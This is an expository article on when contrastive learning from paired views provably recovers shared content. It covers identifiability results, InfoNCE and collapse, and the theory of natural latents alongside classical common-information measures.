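# Identifying the content shared between views, and whether it is a natural latent

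## Views, latents and what it means to identify them

Representation learning trains a system to turn raw data, such as the pixels of an image, into a short list of numbers that later tasks can use. Much of it now works without human labels. One common method takes two observations of the same thing, called views, and trains a neural network to give them similar codes. The views might be two crops of one photograph, or a picture and its caption, so they share some content and differ in the rest. Identifiability theory, which grew out of statistics and signal processing, has theorems on whether the network learns exactly what the views share, and whether a second network, trained separately, would learn the same thing. These theorems also bear on a newer idea, the natural latent, which is a hidden variable that accounts for all the dependence between the views and that an observer could compute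 from any one of them.

### Two photographs of one mug

Suppose a photographer takes two pictures of a mug from the same spot, one under a bright lamp and one under a dim lamp. A handful of quantities fixes each picture: the height and width of the mug, its colour, the brightness of the lamp. These are latents, because the camera does not record them directly. The theory collects them in a vector $z$ and treats the whole process of picture-taking as a function $f$, the mixing function, so that $x = f(z)$. For the two photographs,

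$$x_1 = f(c, s_1), \qquad x_2 = f(c, s_2).$$

Here $c$ is the content, the latents that keep their value in both views (height, width, colour), and $s$ is the style, the latents that may differ (brightness). Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021) use this set-up in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*. They also assume that $f$ is smooth and invertible, so no two settings of the latents produce the same picture. Invertibility is a real restriction, because a mug with its handle turned away from the camera may look just like a mug without one, and then no function of the picture can determine whether the mug has a handle.

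Often there is only one photograph, and software makes the second view by cropping, flipping, blurring or recolouring it, which is called data augmentation. Von Kügelgen and colleagues treat the altered image as what $f$ would have produced from a latent vector $\tilde z$ with the same content and partly new style. They let only some style latents change at a time, since a colour distortion does not move objects and a horizontal flip does not change their colour. The latents can also depend on each other. For example, the kind of object may influence its colour.

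Under this definition, what counts as content depends on how the views are paired. If the software recolours images at random, the mug's colour becomes style, although nothing about the mug has changed.

### Agreement among all the models that fit

Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, call a model with parameter $\theta$ identifiable if $P_{\theta_1} = P_{\theta_2}$ implies $\theta_1 = \theta_2$, meaning that two parameters that generate the same distribution of observations must be equal. In one of their examples, a computer draws a number from a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and prints "heads" if the number is positive. This model is not identifiable because the chance of heads depends only on the ratio $\mu/\sigma$. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 fits any record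 of tosses exactly as well as a mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 4, so no estimation method can distinguish them from the tosses alone, however many there are.

Strict equality is usually too strong a requirement. *Position* (Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of colour, which can be written as amounts of red, green and blue or as hue, saturation and brightness, with identical images either way. Theorists therefore require equivalence instead. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) uses a definition in which any two models in the class that give the same distribution of observations must be equivalent under a stated relation. The choice of relation sets the grade of identifiability, and the grades differ a good deal in what they guarantee. Suppose the true content of a picture is a mug of height $h =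 2$ and width $w = 1$ in some unit.

| Latents identified up to | A code this allows for the mug | What stays undetermined |
|---|---|---|
| A rotation | $\left(\frac{h+w}{\sqrt 2}, \frac{w-h}{\sqrt 2}\right) \approx (2.12, -0.71)$ | Which direction in the code is height. Distances between mugs survive. |
| An invertible linear map | $(h+w,\; h+2w) = (3, 4)$ | The direction and also the distances. A weighted sum of the coordinates still gives height. |
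| Reordering and rescaling of single factors | $(-2w,\; 3h) = (-2, 6)$ | Which coordinate is height, its sign and its unit. |
| Reordering and an invertible function of each factor | $(w+w^3,\; h^3) = (2, 8)$ | The same, and the spacing: equal steps in height need not be equal steps in the code. |
| An invertible function of the block | $(h+w^2,\; w+(h+w^2)^2) = (3, 10)$ | Everything about the single factors. |

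The last grade, block-identifiability, is the weakest, since it permits every code in the table. It guarantees that two mugs get the same code only if they have the same height and width, and that the code does not depend on the lamp's brightness. Two networks that meet this condition therefore hold the same information about the content. But a simple readout may not find the height in both, because the function that translates one code into the other can be arbitrarily complicated.

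The usual aim in recovering single factors from nonlinear mixtures is to identify them up to reordering and an invertible function of each factor. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) treats this remaining ambiguity as trivial and compares it to the unknown order and scale in the linear case.

### Why one view is not enough

Hyvärinen and colleagues recount that statisticians met the problem of identifying latents decades ago in factor analysis, which explains a set of measurements by hidden Gaussian factors. In representation learning, researchers have studied it mainly in a close relative of that method, independent component analysis (ICA). For example, an analyst might want to recover the separate voices of several people talking at once from microphones that each record a mixture. The linear version of ICA assumes $X = AZ + \mu$, where the sources $Z$ are independent of one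 another and $A$ is an unknown matrix. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (Forré, 2026) lists the ambiguities that always remain. One can reorder the sources, rescale a source (for example, double it and halve the matching column of $A$), or shift a source and adjust the offset $\mu$ to compensate. Gaussian sources add a more serious ambiguity. If $Z$ consists of independent standard Gaussians, then so does $QZ$ for every rotation $Q$, so $A$ and $AQ$ give the data the same distribution. If at most one source is Gaussian and $A$ is invertible, order, scale and offset are the only ambiguities left.

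This no longer holds once the mixing function may be nonlinear. As Forré states it, Hyvärinen and Pajunen's 1999 result is that any random vector with a positive density can be written as $f(Z)$ for some $Z$ with mutually independent components, and that infinitely many such representations exist. We can therefore learn almost nothing about which latents are the true ones from their independence.

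The proof starts from a device that Darmois found in the early 1950s. Take an observation that consists of two numbers, $U$ and $V$, and compute

$$y_1 = \Pr(U \le u), \qquad y_2 = \Pr(V \le v \mid U = u).$$

The first number, $y_1$, is the rank of $u$ among all values of $U$. The second, $y_2$, is the rank of $v$ among only those observations that share the same $u$. Both ranks are uniform between 0 and 1, and $y_2$ is uniform whatever the value of $u$, so it is independent of $y_1$. A third and fourth number can be built the same way. The method works on any data with a density, even if the true latents were not independent.

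A case that one can compute by hand shows how far the result may lie from the truth. Let two independent factors $a$ and $b$ each be uniform between 0 and 1, and let the observation be $u = a + b$, $v = b$. When $a + b \le 1$ the construction gives

$$y_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(a+b)^2, \qquad y_2 = \frac{b}{a+b},$$

and a similar pair of formulas covers the other half. For $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.4$ the code is $(0.18, 0.67)$. The two numbers are perfectly independent across the data, and each of them mixes $a$ with $b$. A linear method would have succeeded here, because uniform variables are not Gaussian. The freedom to use any function at all is what spoils the answer. There is nothing special about starting with $u$, either: as Hyvärinen and colleagues point out, one may first apply a transformation to the data and start from that, so that practically any function of the observation can pass for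 an independent component.

Requiring the recovered latents to have the right distribution does not help identify them. Gresele and colleagues describe how to transform each latent to be Gaussian, rotate the latents, and then undo the transformation. This mixes the latents' values together but does not change their distribution. They add that no fixed prior over the latents, independent or otherwise, would be sufficient for independent draws of single observations.

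All of this concerns single observations drawn independently from one distribution. Researchers have recovered identifiability by adding structure, most often an observed extra variable such as a time stamp or an experimental condition. The distributions of the latents change with this variable, but the latents remain independent given its value. Each value therefore adds its own independence constraints, and a false code has to satisfy all of them.

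A second view does something similar. A collection of photographs gives the distribution of $x_1$, while a collection of pairs gives the joint distribution of $x_1$ and $x_2$, so we also know which pictures belong together. In the example, suppose $a$ is content and $b$ is style. Photographing the same object under another lamp keeps $a$ at 0.2 and moves $b$ to 0.7. The Darmois code moves from $(0.18, 0.67)$ to about $(0.41, 0.78)$. Both coordinates change, so neither can be the content. We could not have learned this from single photographs.

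The codes that stay the same between the two views of every pair are functions of $a$ alone, such as $a$ itself or $\log a$. With several content latents, they are functions of the whole group, and such pairs give no reason to prefer one function over another. Block-identifiability is therefore the natural grade for the content and style model, and von Kügelgen and colleagues proved that paired views achieve it under suitable conditions on how the style changes. Earlier work on two views had the stronger goal of identifying individual factors, but it assumed that the factors were independent and that any of them might change between views.

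One more function of $a$ stays put in every pair, and it is useless: the constant.

### InfoNCE, and how a code can collapse

A training method must therefore reward agreement between views and penalise the constant code. Three quantities from information theory help to state how. The entropy $H(X) = \mathbb{E}[-\log p(X)]$ measures how uncertain we are about $X$ before seeing it (one bit for a fair coin). The conditional entropy $H(X \mid Y)$ is the average uncertainty about $X$ that remains once we know $Y$. The mutual information $I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$ is how much knowing $Y$ reduces our uncertainty about $X$ on average, and it is zero exactly when $X$ and $Y$ are independent.

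InfoNCE is the loss that most of the later theory analyses. Van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, introduced it as a guessing game. The network receives a view $X_1$ and $N$ candidates, one of which is its true partner $X_2$ while the other $N-1$, the negatives, come from unrelated examples. An encoder $g$ turns each view into a vector of length one, and the loss is

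$$\mathcal{L}_N = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{\exp\big(g(X_1)\cdot g(X_2)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp\big(g(X_1)\cdot g(X_2^{(j)})/\tau\big)}\right],$$

where the sum runs over all the candidates and the temperature $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss treats differences in similarity. The fraction is the probability that the network assigns to the true partner. Under a constant code every candidate looks equally good, the fraction is $1/N$, and the loss sits at $\log N$, the value for blind guessing.

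By Bayes' rule, the probability that a given candidate is the partner is proportional to $p(x_2 \mid x_1)/p(x_2)$, that is, to how much likelier the candidate is given $x_1$ than in general. The ideal score reproduces this ratio, so it depends only on how the two views are related. InfoNCE has not held up well as a way of estimating or maximising mutual information, though many people came to read it that way after van den Oord and colleagues showed that $\log N - \mathcal{L}_N$ never exceeds this quantity. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues, 2025) proves that with a finite number of candidates the bound never reaches the true value, unless that value is zero. If the views share 2 bits, the bound cannot pass 1.19 bits with 4 candidates or 1.93 bits with 64. The learned score also matches the ratio only up to a factor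 that may vary with $x_1$. The paper also introduces a corrected loss that estimates mutual information much better, but this loss gave no better representations in tests. So accurate measurement of information does not seem to be what makes contrastive training work.

Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, offer a more useful reading. As the number of negatives $M = N-1$ grows, the loss minus $\log M$ approaches

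$$-\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\big[g(X_1)\cdot g(X_2)\big] \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{X}\Big[\log \mathbb{E}_{X^-}\, e^{\,g(X^-)\cdot g(X)/\tau}\Big],$$

with $X$ and $X^-$ two unrelated observations. The first term is at its lowest exactly when both views of a pair always receive the same vector, which they call perfect alignment. An encoder that spreads its vectors evenly over the sphere minimises the second, if such an encoder exists; this is uniformity. Alignment strips out whatever differs between the views, and uniformity keeps different examples apart, so between them they push roughly toward all of the content and none of the style.

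Alignment and uniformity cannot both be perfect on a finite training set. If every augmentation of an image maps to the same point, a thousand images give at most a thousand points, which cannot cover a sphere.

A constant encoder is perfectly aligned, and theorists call that outcome complete collapse. InfoNCE prevents it with negatives. Other methods prevent it without negatives, for instance by pushing the correlations between different coordinates of the code toward zero. A milder failure can still occur with many of these methods. *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning* (2021) reports contrastive networks whose vectors all lie in a lower-dimensional subspace of the available space, and traces this to strong augmentation and to a drift toward low-rank solutions during training. Engineers usually add a small extra network, the projector, apply the loss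 to its output, and discard it after training. According to *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023), the milder collapse appears after the projector, to a degree that varies with the method, and is absent in the layer before it.

Dimensional collapse complicates identifiability because some of the content may be lost with the collapsed dimensions. The theorems describe encoders that reach the optimum of the loss on unlimited data. Reizinger and colleagues, who advocate the theory, wrote in 2025 that it could not yet explain dimensional collapse or why the projector helps.

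## Mediation, redundancy and natural latents

Identifiability theorems compare models of one kind, such as those with a smooth invertible mixing function. John Wentworth and David Lorell, who developed the theory of natural latents in a series of forum posts, wanted a guarantee without that restriction. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world but explain them with different hidden variables. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be certain that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever kind of model Bob uses. The answer depends on two conditions, mediation and redundancy.

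### The two conditions

Their standard example is a container of gas at equilibrium. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be the positions and speeds of all the molecules in two chunks of the gas that lie well apart, and let $\Lambda$ be the temperature. The chunks are dependent, because fast molecules in one suggest a hot gas and therefore fast molecules in the other. But someone who already knows the temperature learns practically nothing about one chunk from the other. The temperature mediates between them:

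$$P(x_1, x_2 \mid \lambda) = P(x_1 \mid \lambda)\,P(x_2 \mid \lambda).$$

If this holds only roughly, Wentworth and Lorell measure the error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-ratio of two probability distributions, between the true distribution and the factorised one. For two views it equals a conditional mutual information, so mediation holds to within $\varepsilon$ when

$$I(X_1;X_2\mid\Lambda)\le\varepsilon.$$

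Redundancy means that either chunk alone gives the temperature. In the exact case there are functions with $\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$, and in the approximate case

$$H(\Lambda\mid X_1)\le\varepsilon,\qquad H(\Lambda\mid X_2)\le\varepsilon.$$

A latent that satisfies both conditions is a natural latent. Each condition is easy to satisfy alone. A constant is perfectly redundant, and $X_1$ itself is a perfect mediator, because once $X_1$ is known, $X_2$ gives no further information about it. In a photograph of a bicycle, the bicycle's colour is redundant over small patches, but it does not mediate between them if they also share the lighting.

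Wentworth and Lorell's earlier posts used a weaker, "stochastic" form of redundancy:

$$I(\Lambda;X_2\mid X_1)\le\varepsilon,\qquad I(\Lambda;X_1\mid X_2)\le\varepsilon.$$

Under the weak form, someone who has one view learns nothing more about $\Lambda$ from the other, but neither view has to determine $\Lambda$. If Alice appends a private coin toss to the temperature, the weak errors do not change, because the toss is unrelated to the gas, but the entropy of her latent given either chunk rises by one bit. The entropy form always implies the weak form, because $I(\Lambda;X_2\mid X_1)$ cannot exceed $H(\Lambda\mid X_1)$. The weak form also guarantees less. In *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents*, it guarantees only that one agent's latent is a function of the other's plus independent noise, and the post announcing the 2025 paper calls such guarantees much less satisfying conceptually.

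The entropy form is awkward for continuous latents such as temperature. Karakasis and Saad (2026) explain why in *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond*. Rounding a continuous variable to steps of width $\Delta$ gives an entropy of about $h - \log\Delta$, where the constant $h$ is the differential entropy, and this grows without limit as the steps shrink. If a chunk of gas fixes the temperature only to within a millionth of a degree, the remaining entropy is still infinite. Using $h$ itself does not help, since it can be negative and changes with the unit of measurement. To apply the entropy form, one must first round the temperature, and the errors depend on how coarsely, whereas conditional mutual information needs no rounding.

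### A mediator determines every redundant latent

The central theorem is that if a latent $\Lambda$ mediates between the views $X_1$ and $X_2$, and another latent $\Lambda'$ is redundant over them, then $\Lambda'$ is a function of $\Lambda$.

The exact case has a short proof. Redundancy gives $\Lambda' = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$. Given a value $\lambda$ of the mediator, the views are independent, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are independent too. Suppose $\Lambda'$ takes some value with probability $p$ given $\lambda$. Then $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ both take that value with probability $p$, because they are equal, and with probability $p^2$, because they are independent. So $p = p^2$, which means $p$ is 0 or 1, and each $\lambda$ goes with a single value of $\Lambda'$.

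Wentworth and Lorell prove the approximate version by manipulating diagrams, for any number of views. For two views, the chain rule for information is enough:

$$\begin{aligned}
H(\Lambda'\mid\Lambda) &= I(\Lambda';X_1\mid\Lambda) + H(\Lambda'\mid\Lambda,X_1)\\
&\le I(\Lambda',X_2;X_1\mid\Lambda) + H(\Lambda'\mid X_1)\\
&= I(X_1;X_2\mid\Lambda) + I(\Lambda';X_1\mid\Lambda,X_2) + H(\Lambda'\mid X_1)\\
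&\le \varepsilon_{\text{med}} + H(\Lambda'\mid X_2) + H(\Lambda'\mid X_1)\;\le\;\varepsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\,\varepsilon_{\text{red}}.
\end{aligned}$$

They also work through a numerical example. Carol has a coin whose bias is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. She flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails won, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The first batch determines its winner, and the second leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about that winner, nearly all of it from coins so close to fair that either side could easily have won. The general bound implies that the bias determines the winner to within about 0.12 bits. But the two redundancy errors enter the chain above separately, and one of them is zero here, so the bound tightens to 0.058 bits.

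The error bound gets worse as the number of views grows, so Wentworth and Lorell advise grouping observations, for example by treating 1,000 rolls of a die as two views (the first 500 rolls and the last 500) rather than 1,000.

### Translation between two agents

A natural latent is redundant, so every mediator determines it, which makes it the smallest mediator. Because it is also a mediator, it determines every redundant latent and is the largest of them. Two natural latents over the same views therefore determine each other, so they can differ only by an invertible recoding, the same freedom that block-identifiability leaves. In the approximate case, each of the two has an entropy of at most $\varepsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\varepsilon_{\text{red}}$ given the other.

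Suppose Alice and Bob assign the same distribution to $(X_1, X_2)$, and each has a latent that mediates between the views. Then Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever mediator he uses, if and only if hers is natural. The "if" direction follows from minimality. For the converse, Bob may use either $X_1$ or $X_2$ as his latent, because each is always a mediator. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of $X_1$ alone and of $X_2$ alone, which is redundancy.

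The converse depends heavily on Bob making these unhelpful choices. An agent who stores a whole raw view has not explained anything, and if Alice knew that Bob compresses his observations, she might be able to translate between them without a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge this by limiting the claim to the case without further constraints. The other direction is more useful because it assumes nothing about how Bob's model works inside.

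*Why Care About Natural Latents?*, an earlier forum post, applies it to neural networks. Suppose Alice models a list of numbers as rolls of a biased die, and a network has learned to predict the same list equally well. If a researcher finds activations in the network that mediate between the first hundred numbers and the next hundred, those activations must encode the bias, perhaps along with other things. Conversely, the bias determines any activations that the researcher can estimate from either hundred alone. These claims are only about what information is present. As with block-identifiability, the function that recovers the bias from the activations may be very complicated, and the researcher still has to find activations that mediate.

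### When a natural latent exists

Many pairs of views have no natural latent. Exact redundancy requires a deterministic constraint between the views, $f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$ with probability 1, and mediation requires the views to be independent given the value of $f_1(X_1)$. These conditions are also sufficient, so an exact natural latent exists if and only if the views are independent given the value of some deterministic constraint between them.

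We can picture the joint distribution as a table with a row for each value of $X_1$ and a column for each value of $X_2$. An exact natural latent exists if we can reorder the rows and columns so that all the probability lies in separate blocks along the diagonal, with the row and column independent within each block. The latent is the label of the block. If no entry is zero, there is only one block, so the only candidate is a constant, which is a natural latent only when the views are independent.

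An earlier post, *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, has an example that matches this case. Alice draws random green and purple lines. Bob gets a copy of only the green lines and adds random purple lines. The green lines appear in full in both pictures, and nothing else connects the pictures, so the green lines are a natural latent. The post also gives three flips of a coin with unknown bias as a case with no natural latent. The bias mediates between the flips, but one flip does not determine it. Any redundant latent must be computable from a single flip, so it can hold at most that flip's one bit. Knowing the first flip does not make the other two independent.

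The natural latent also depends on which parts of the world one compares. For distant chunks of gas inside one piston, it is the temperature, pressure and density together. For two pistons that push against each other, it is the pressure alone, because their temperatures and densities can differ. Similarly, the content shared between views depends on which views are paired.

### Two older measures of what the views share

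Information theorists asked what two variables have in common long before anyone spoke of natural latents, and they arrived at two quantities. Péter Gács and János Körner (1973) looked for the most informative variable that one can compute from each view alone. Its entropy is

$$K(X_1;X_2) = \max_W H(W)\quad\text{subject to}\quad W = f(X_1) = g(X_2).$$

The variable that attains the maximum is the Gács–Körner common part, and it is unique up to relabelling. In the table, it labels the finest blocks into which the rows and columns separate, whether or not the views are independent within those blocks.

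Aaron Wyner (1975) began with mediation instead. His common information is

$$C(X_1;X_2) = \min_W I(X_1,X_2;W)\quad\text{subject to}\quad X_1\perp X_2\mid W,$$

that is, the least that a latent must carry about the views in order to make them independent.

Karakasis and Saad show that the mutual information always lies between these two. If $W$ is a function of each view, then $I(X_1;X_2) = H(W) + I(X_1;X_2\mid W)$, so $H(W)$ cannot exceed $I(X_1;X_2)$. If instead $W$ mediates, then $I(X_1,X_2;W)\ge I(X_1;W)\ge I(X_1;X_2)$, where the last step holds because everything that $X_2$ reveals about $X_1$ goes through $W$. Hence

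$$K(X_1;X_2)\;\le\; I(X_1;X_2)\;\le\; C(X_1;X_2).$$

If an exact natural latent $W$ exists, then $I(X_1;X_2\mid W) = 0$, and the identity gives $H(W) = I(X_1;X_2)$. Since $W$ is a function of the views, it carries $H(W)$ bits about them, so all three quantities are equal. Conversely, if $K = I$, the identity implies that the views share no further information given the common part, so the common part mediates and is a natural latent. Wyner credited M. Kaplan with an equivalent description, in which each view splits into a shared part $V$ and a private part, and the private parts are independent given $V$.

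*Two Classical Answers to "What do Two Variables Share?"* (2026), a forum post that connects these quantities to natural latents, shows that even a little noise can make them differ. The table uses its examples, with values in bits.

| Pair of views | $K$ | $I$ | $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fair bit that both views contain, plus private noise | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A fair bit, and a copy that a fresh random bit replaces 1% of the time | 0 | 0.955 | 0.995 |
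| A fair bit, and a copy flipped 10% of the time | 0 | 0.531 | 0.873 |
| Two Gaussian variables with correlation 0.8 | 0 | 0.737 | 1.585 |

One per cent noise makes every combination of values possible, so the separate blocks disappear. The Gács–Körner quantity then falls from one bit to zero, although the views still share almost a full bit. For Gaussian variables, it is zero unless they are perfectly correlated. Measured data nearly always contain some noise, so any natural latents in them must be approximate.

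### The price of an approximate natural latent

How small can both errors be at once? A follow-up post by the same writer, *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026), derives an identity from the chain rule that holds for every latent and every pair of views, with redundancy in its weak form:

$$I(\Lambda;X_2\mid X_1) + I(\Lambda;X_1\mid X_2) = I(X_1,X_2;\Lambda) - I(X_1;X_2) + I(X_1;X_2\mid\Lambda).$$

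If mediation is perfect, the last term is zero, and by Wyner's definition the two redundancy errors add up to at least $C - I$. For Gaussian views with correlation $\rho$, this bound is $\log_2(1+\rho)$ bits. It approaches one bit, or half a bit per view, as the views become nearly identical, and drops to zero only when they are identical.

Allowing some mediation error can reduce the redundancy errors. The post works out this trade-off for Gaussian views, using an earlier result by Erixhen Sula and Michael Gastpar. At a correlation of 0.8, no latent can bring all the errors below about 0.16 bits, and for nearly identical views the limit is about 0.21 bits. These limits also apply to the entropy form, because its errors are never smaller than the weak errors.

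Whether a fifth of a bit matters depends on how much the views share. As the correlation approaches 1, the mutual information grows without bound while the limit stays the same, so strongly related views can have a latent that is natural for most purposes. At a correlation of 0.5, the views share only 0.21 bits, and a latent that explains all of this leaves a redundancy error of 0.29 bits per view, so it is hard to call the latent a shared concept.

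The same problem affects the biased die, an example Wentworth and Lorell often use. Suppose Alice and Bob each see a long run of rolls from the same two-outcome die, whose bias is unknown. The bias mediates exactly between the two runs. But when Alice also sees Bob's run, her sample doubles and the variance of her estimate halves, which gives her another half a bit of information about the bias, however long the runs are. The redundancy error of the exact bias therefore never shrinks to zero. Rounding the bias reduces this error but worsens mediation, because the two runs are still correlated through the digits that were rounded away.

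### Tiny mixtures, and the repair of the weaker theory

So far Alice and Bob have agreed perfectly about the observable distribution. In *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (June 2024), Wentworth showed that if they only nearly agree, as measured by KL divergence, their natural latents need not nearly match.

His example is a channel that takes in a million random bits $X_1$ and puts out a million bits $X_2$. Alice is almost certain that the channel copies its input, but gives probability $2^{-50}$ to the output being unrelated noise. Bob has these probabilities reversed. The KL divergence between their distributions is about 50 bits in either direction, because each gives probability $2^{-50}$ to the case the other is almost certain of. Under Alice's distribution, $X_1$ is a natural latent with an error of about $10^6\cdot 2^{-50}$ bits, less than a billionth of a bit. Under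 Bob's, a constant is a natural latent with about the same error. Alice's latent carries a million bits about the views, while Bob's carries none. With an $n$-bit channel and a mixing probability of $2^{-m}$, the divergence is about $m$ bits, the errors are about $n/2^m$ bits, and the latents differ by $n$ bits. The difference between the latents can therefore be exponentially larger than the divergence.

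Some readers doubted that this was a defect. One commenter pointed out that a short paper can settle which of two theories of the brain is right, and a researcher who reads it will reorganise her concepts after taking in very little information. Another suggested that a sensible agent would keep a separate latent for each hypothesis, instead of one for the mixture. Both points are fair. The example also has small errors only if $m$ is well above $\log_2 n$, so for the million-bit channel the divergence must exceed 20 bits. The construction does not cover agents whose distributions differ by a small fraction of a bit.

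Wentworth also tried a repair that builds a latent from any distribution by redrawing each view from its distribution given the others. In the channel example, the two latents built this way still differ by about a million bits in what they carry, but Alice and Bob agree to within roughly 100 bits on what each value of the latent implies about the views. In July 2024 he added a bound of this kind for any two distributions, but it grows with the number of variables, and he called it mediocre. A reply in the later forum discussion of the 2025 paper confirmed that the theorems are not always robust when agents agree only approximately on the observables.

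Another gap was whether the existence of an approximate natural latent in the weak sense of redundancy always implies the existence of one in the entropy sense, with a comparable error. In the exact case it does, because the label of the block is such a latent. Wentworth and Lorell offered a bounty for a proof of the approximate case, and in 2025 they announced their own. It began by redrawing the latent from its distribution given one view, and relied on the assumption that this keeps the errors small. The announcement of the 2025 paper at first relied on this proof, but they then added a correction saying that the proof had a fatal flaw and the problem was still open. About a year later they announced a new proof. The theorems on mediators, redundant latents and translation do not depend on it, since they start from the entropy form.

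## Content as the part that augmentation leaves unchanged

Two agents with natural latents can translate between those latents, but this result gives no procedure for finding one in pixels. Von Kügelgen and colleagues started from a procedure that engineers already use, contrastive training on augmented images, and asked what assumptions guarantee that the best possible code contains all of the content and none of the style.

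### How the second view arises

In their model, an image with $n_c$ content latents and $n_s$ style latents is $x = f(c,s)$, and its augmented partner is $\tilde x = f(c,\tilde s)$. The style changes in two steps. A random draw first picks a set $A$ of style latents. The latents in $A$ then get new values from a density $p(\tilde s_A\mid s_A)$, which may depend on the old values, while every other latent keeps its value:

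$$p(\tilde c,\tilde s\mid c,s,A)=\delta(\tilde c-c)\;\delta(\tilde s_{A^c}-s_{A^c})\;p(\tilde s_A\mid s_A).$$

Here $A^c$ is the set of style latents outside $A$, and $\delta$ puts all the probability on those latents being equal in the two views. For the photographed mug, one draw might change only the lamp's brightness, and the next might change both its brightness and its colour.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues also model the dependence between content and style causally, as $c = f_c(u_c)$ and $s = f_s(c,u_s)$, where $u_c$ and $u_s$ are independent sources of randomness. Content may influence style but not the reverse, since otherwise a change of style would alter the content too. An augmented image is then a counterfactual, the image that would have resulted if an intervention had changed the style and left everything else as it was.

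The dependence of style on content is limited, because the theorems assume a positive density for almost every combination of the two. Green hares can be rarer than brown ones, for example, but they must exist. If the kind of object fixed its colour exactly, most combinations would be impossible and the theorems would not apply.

### Three theorems

A function $g$ block-identifies the content if its first $n_c$ outputs, $\hat c = g(x)_{1:n_c}$, satisfy $\hat c = h(c)$ for some invertible function $h$. The theorems share these assumptions:

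1. The mixing function $f$ is smooth and invertible, and its inverse is smooth.
2. The density $p(c,s)$ is smooth and positive almost everywhere, on an open region without holes.
3. Each style latent belongs to at least one set $A$ that comes up with positive probability. For that set, $p(\tilde s_A\mid s_A)$ is smooth, and it is positive everywhere in some neighbourhood of the old value $s_A$.

One theorem concerns generative models fitted with their own mixing function $\hat f$, latent density and rule for changing style. If such a model satisfies the assumptions with the correct $n_s$ and exactly reproduces the joint distribution of the pairs $(x,\tilde x)$, then $\hat f^{-1}$ block-identifies the content. Von Kügelgen and colleagues note that such models tend not to scale well to complex images.

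Another theorem dispenses with the generative model and trains only an encoder. Any smooth, invertible $g$ that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert g(x)_{1:n_c}-g(\tilde x)_{1:n_c}\big\rVert^2$$

block-identifies the content. Invertibility prevents collapse, since a constant code would lose information. But it also restricts the architecture severely, and the encoders in common use are not invertible.

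The last theorem allows ordinary encoders and adds an entropy term. Let $g$ be any smooth function from images to the cube $(0,1)^{n_c}$ that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g(x)-g(\tilde x)\rVert^2 - H(g(x)),$$

where $H$ is the differential entropy. Then $g$ block-identifies the content. This loss resembles the alignment and uniformity form of InfoNCE, but the match is not exact, because at a fixed temperature InfoNCE gives only a smoothed estimate of the entropy.

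### Why agreement removes style

All three proofs share one argument. Let $h = g\circ f$ be the function that turns the true latents into the learned ones, and let $h_c$ be its first $n_c$ outputs. The first step is to show that

$$h_c(c,s)=h_c(c,\tilde s)\quad\text{with probability 1}.$$

This holds for the generative model because the model keeps its own content fixed and its pairs have the same distribution as the data. It holds for an encoder because the true inverse $f^{-1}$ achieves perfect agreement, so every other minimiser must too.

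Now suppose that $h_c$ depends on some style latent $s_l$, say the lamp's brightness. Then its derivative with respect to brightness is nonzero at some point $(c^*,s^*)$. Because $h$ is smooth, the derivative stays nonzero nearby, so one output of $h_c$ rises or falls steadily while the brightness runs from $s_l^*-\eta$ to $s_l^*+\eta$. Take one view from the upper half of this interval and its partner from the lower half. The disagreement

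$$\psi(c,s,\tilde s)=\lvert h_c(c,s)-h_c(c,\tilde s)\rvert$$

is then positive. It is also continuous, so it stays positive when all the latents move a little, which gives an open set of disagreeing pairs. By the second and third assumptions, real pairs fall into this set with positive probability. That contradicts perfect agreement, so $h_c$ cannot depend on brightness.

The assumption that style can change to any value near its old one is needed here. Suppose the only augmentation is a mirror flip, which moves an object at horizontal position $p$ to $-p$. The position changes in every pair, so it looks like style. But the distance $\lvert p\rvert$ from the middle never changes, so a code can include it and still agree perfectly across the two views.

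When $g$ is invertible, it remains to show that different contents get different codes. Since $h_c$ ignores style, the determinant of the derivative matrix of $h$ is the product of a content factor and a style factor. The determinant is not zero, so neither factor is, and $h_c$ is one-to-one near each point. If two distinct contents still shared a code, the latents with that code would form at least two separate pieces. This is impossible when $h$ is invertible, because on the learned side the latents with that code form one connected piece.

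The argument concerns exact optima. The theorems do not bound how much style can leak into a code that is nearly optimal. For example, if a code depends slightly on brightness, and only when the lamp is almost at full power, this affects few pairs and raises the loss very little.

### Why entropy keeps the content

Without invertibility, a constant code can also agree perfectly across views. The entropy term rules this out. The uniform distribution has the highest differential entropy of any distribution on the cube $(0,1)^{n_c}$, and that entropy is zero, so the loss can never fall below zero. The Darmois construction gives an encoder that reaches zero. Applied to the true content, it yields a smooth function of $c$ whose outputs are uniform on the cube, and the codes agree because the content is the same in both views. Every minimiser must therefore produce codes that agree perfectly and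 are uniform. By the argument above, such an encoder depends on content alone.

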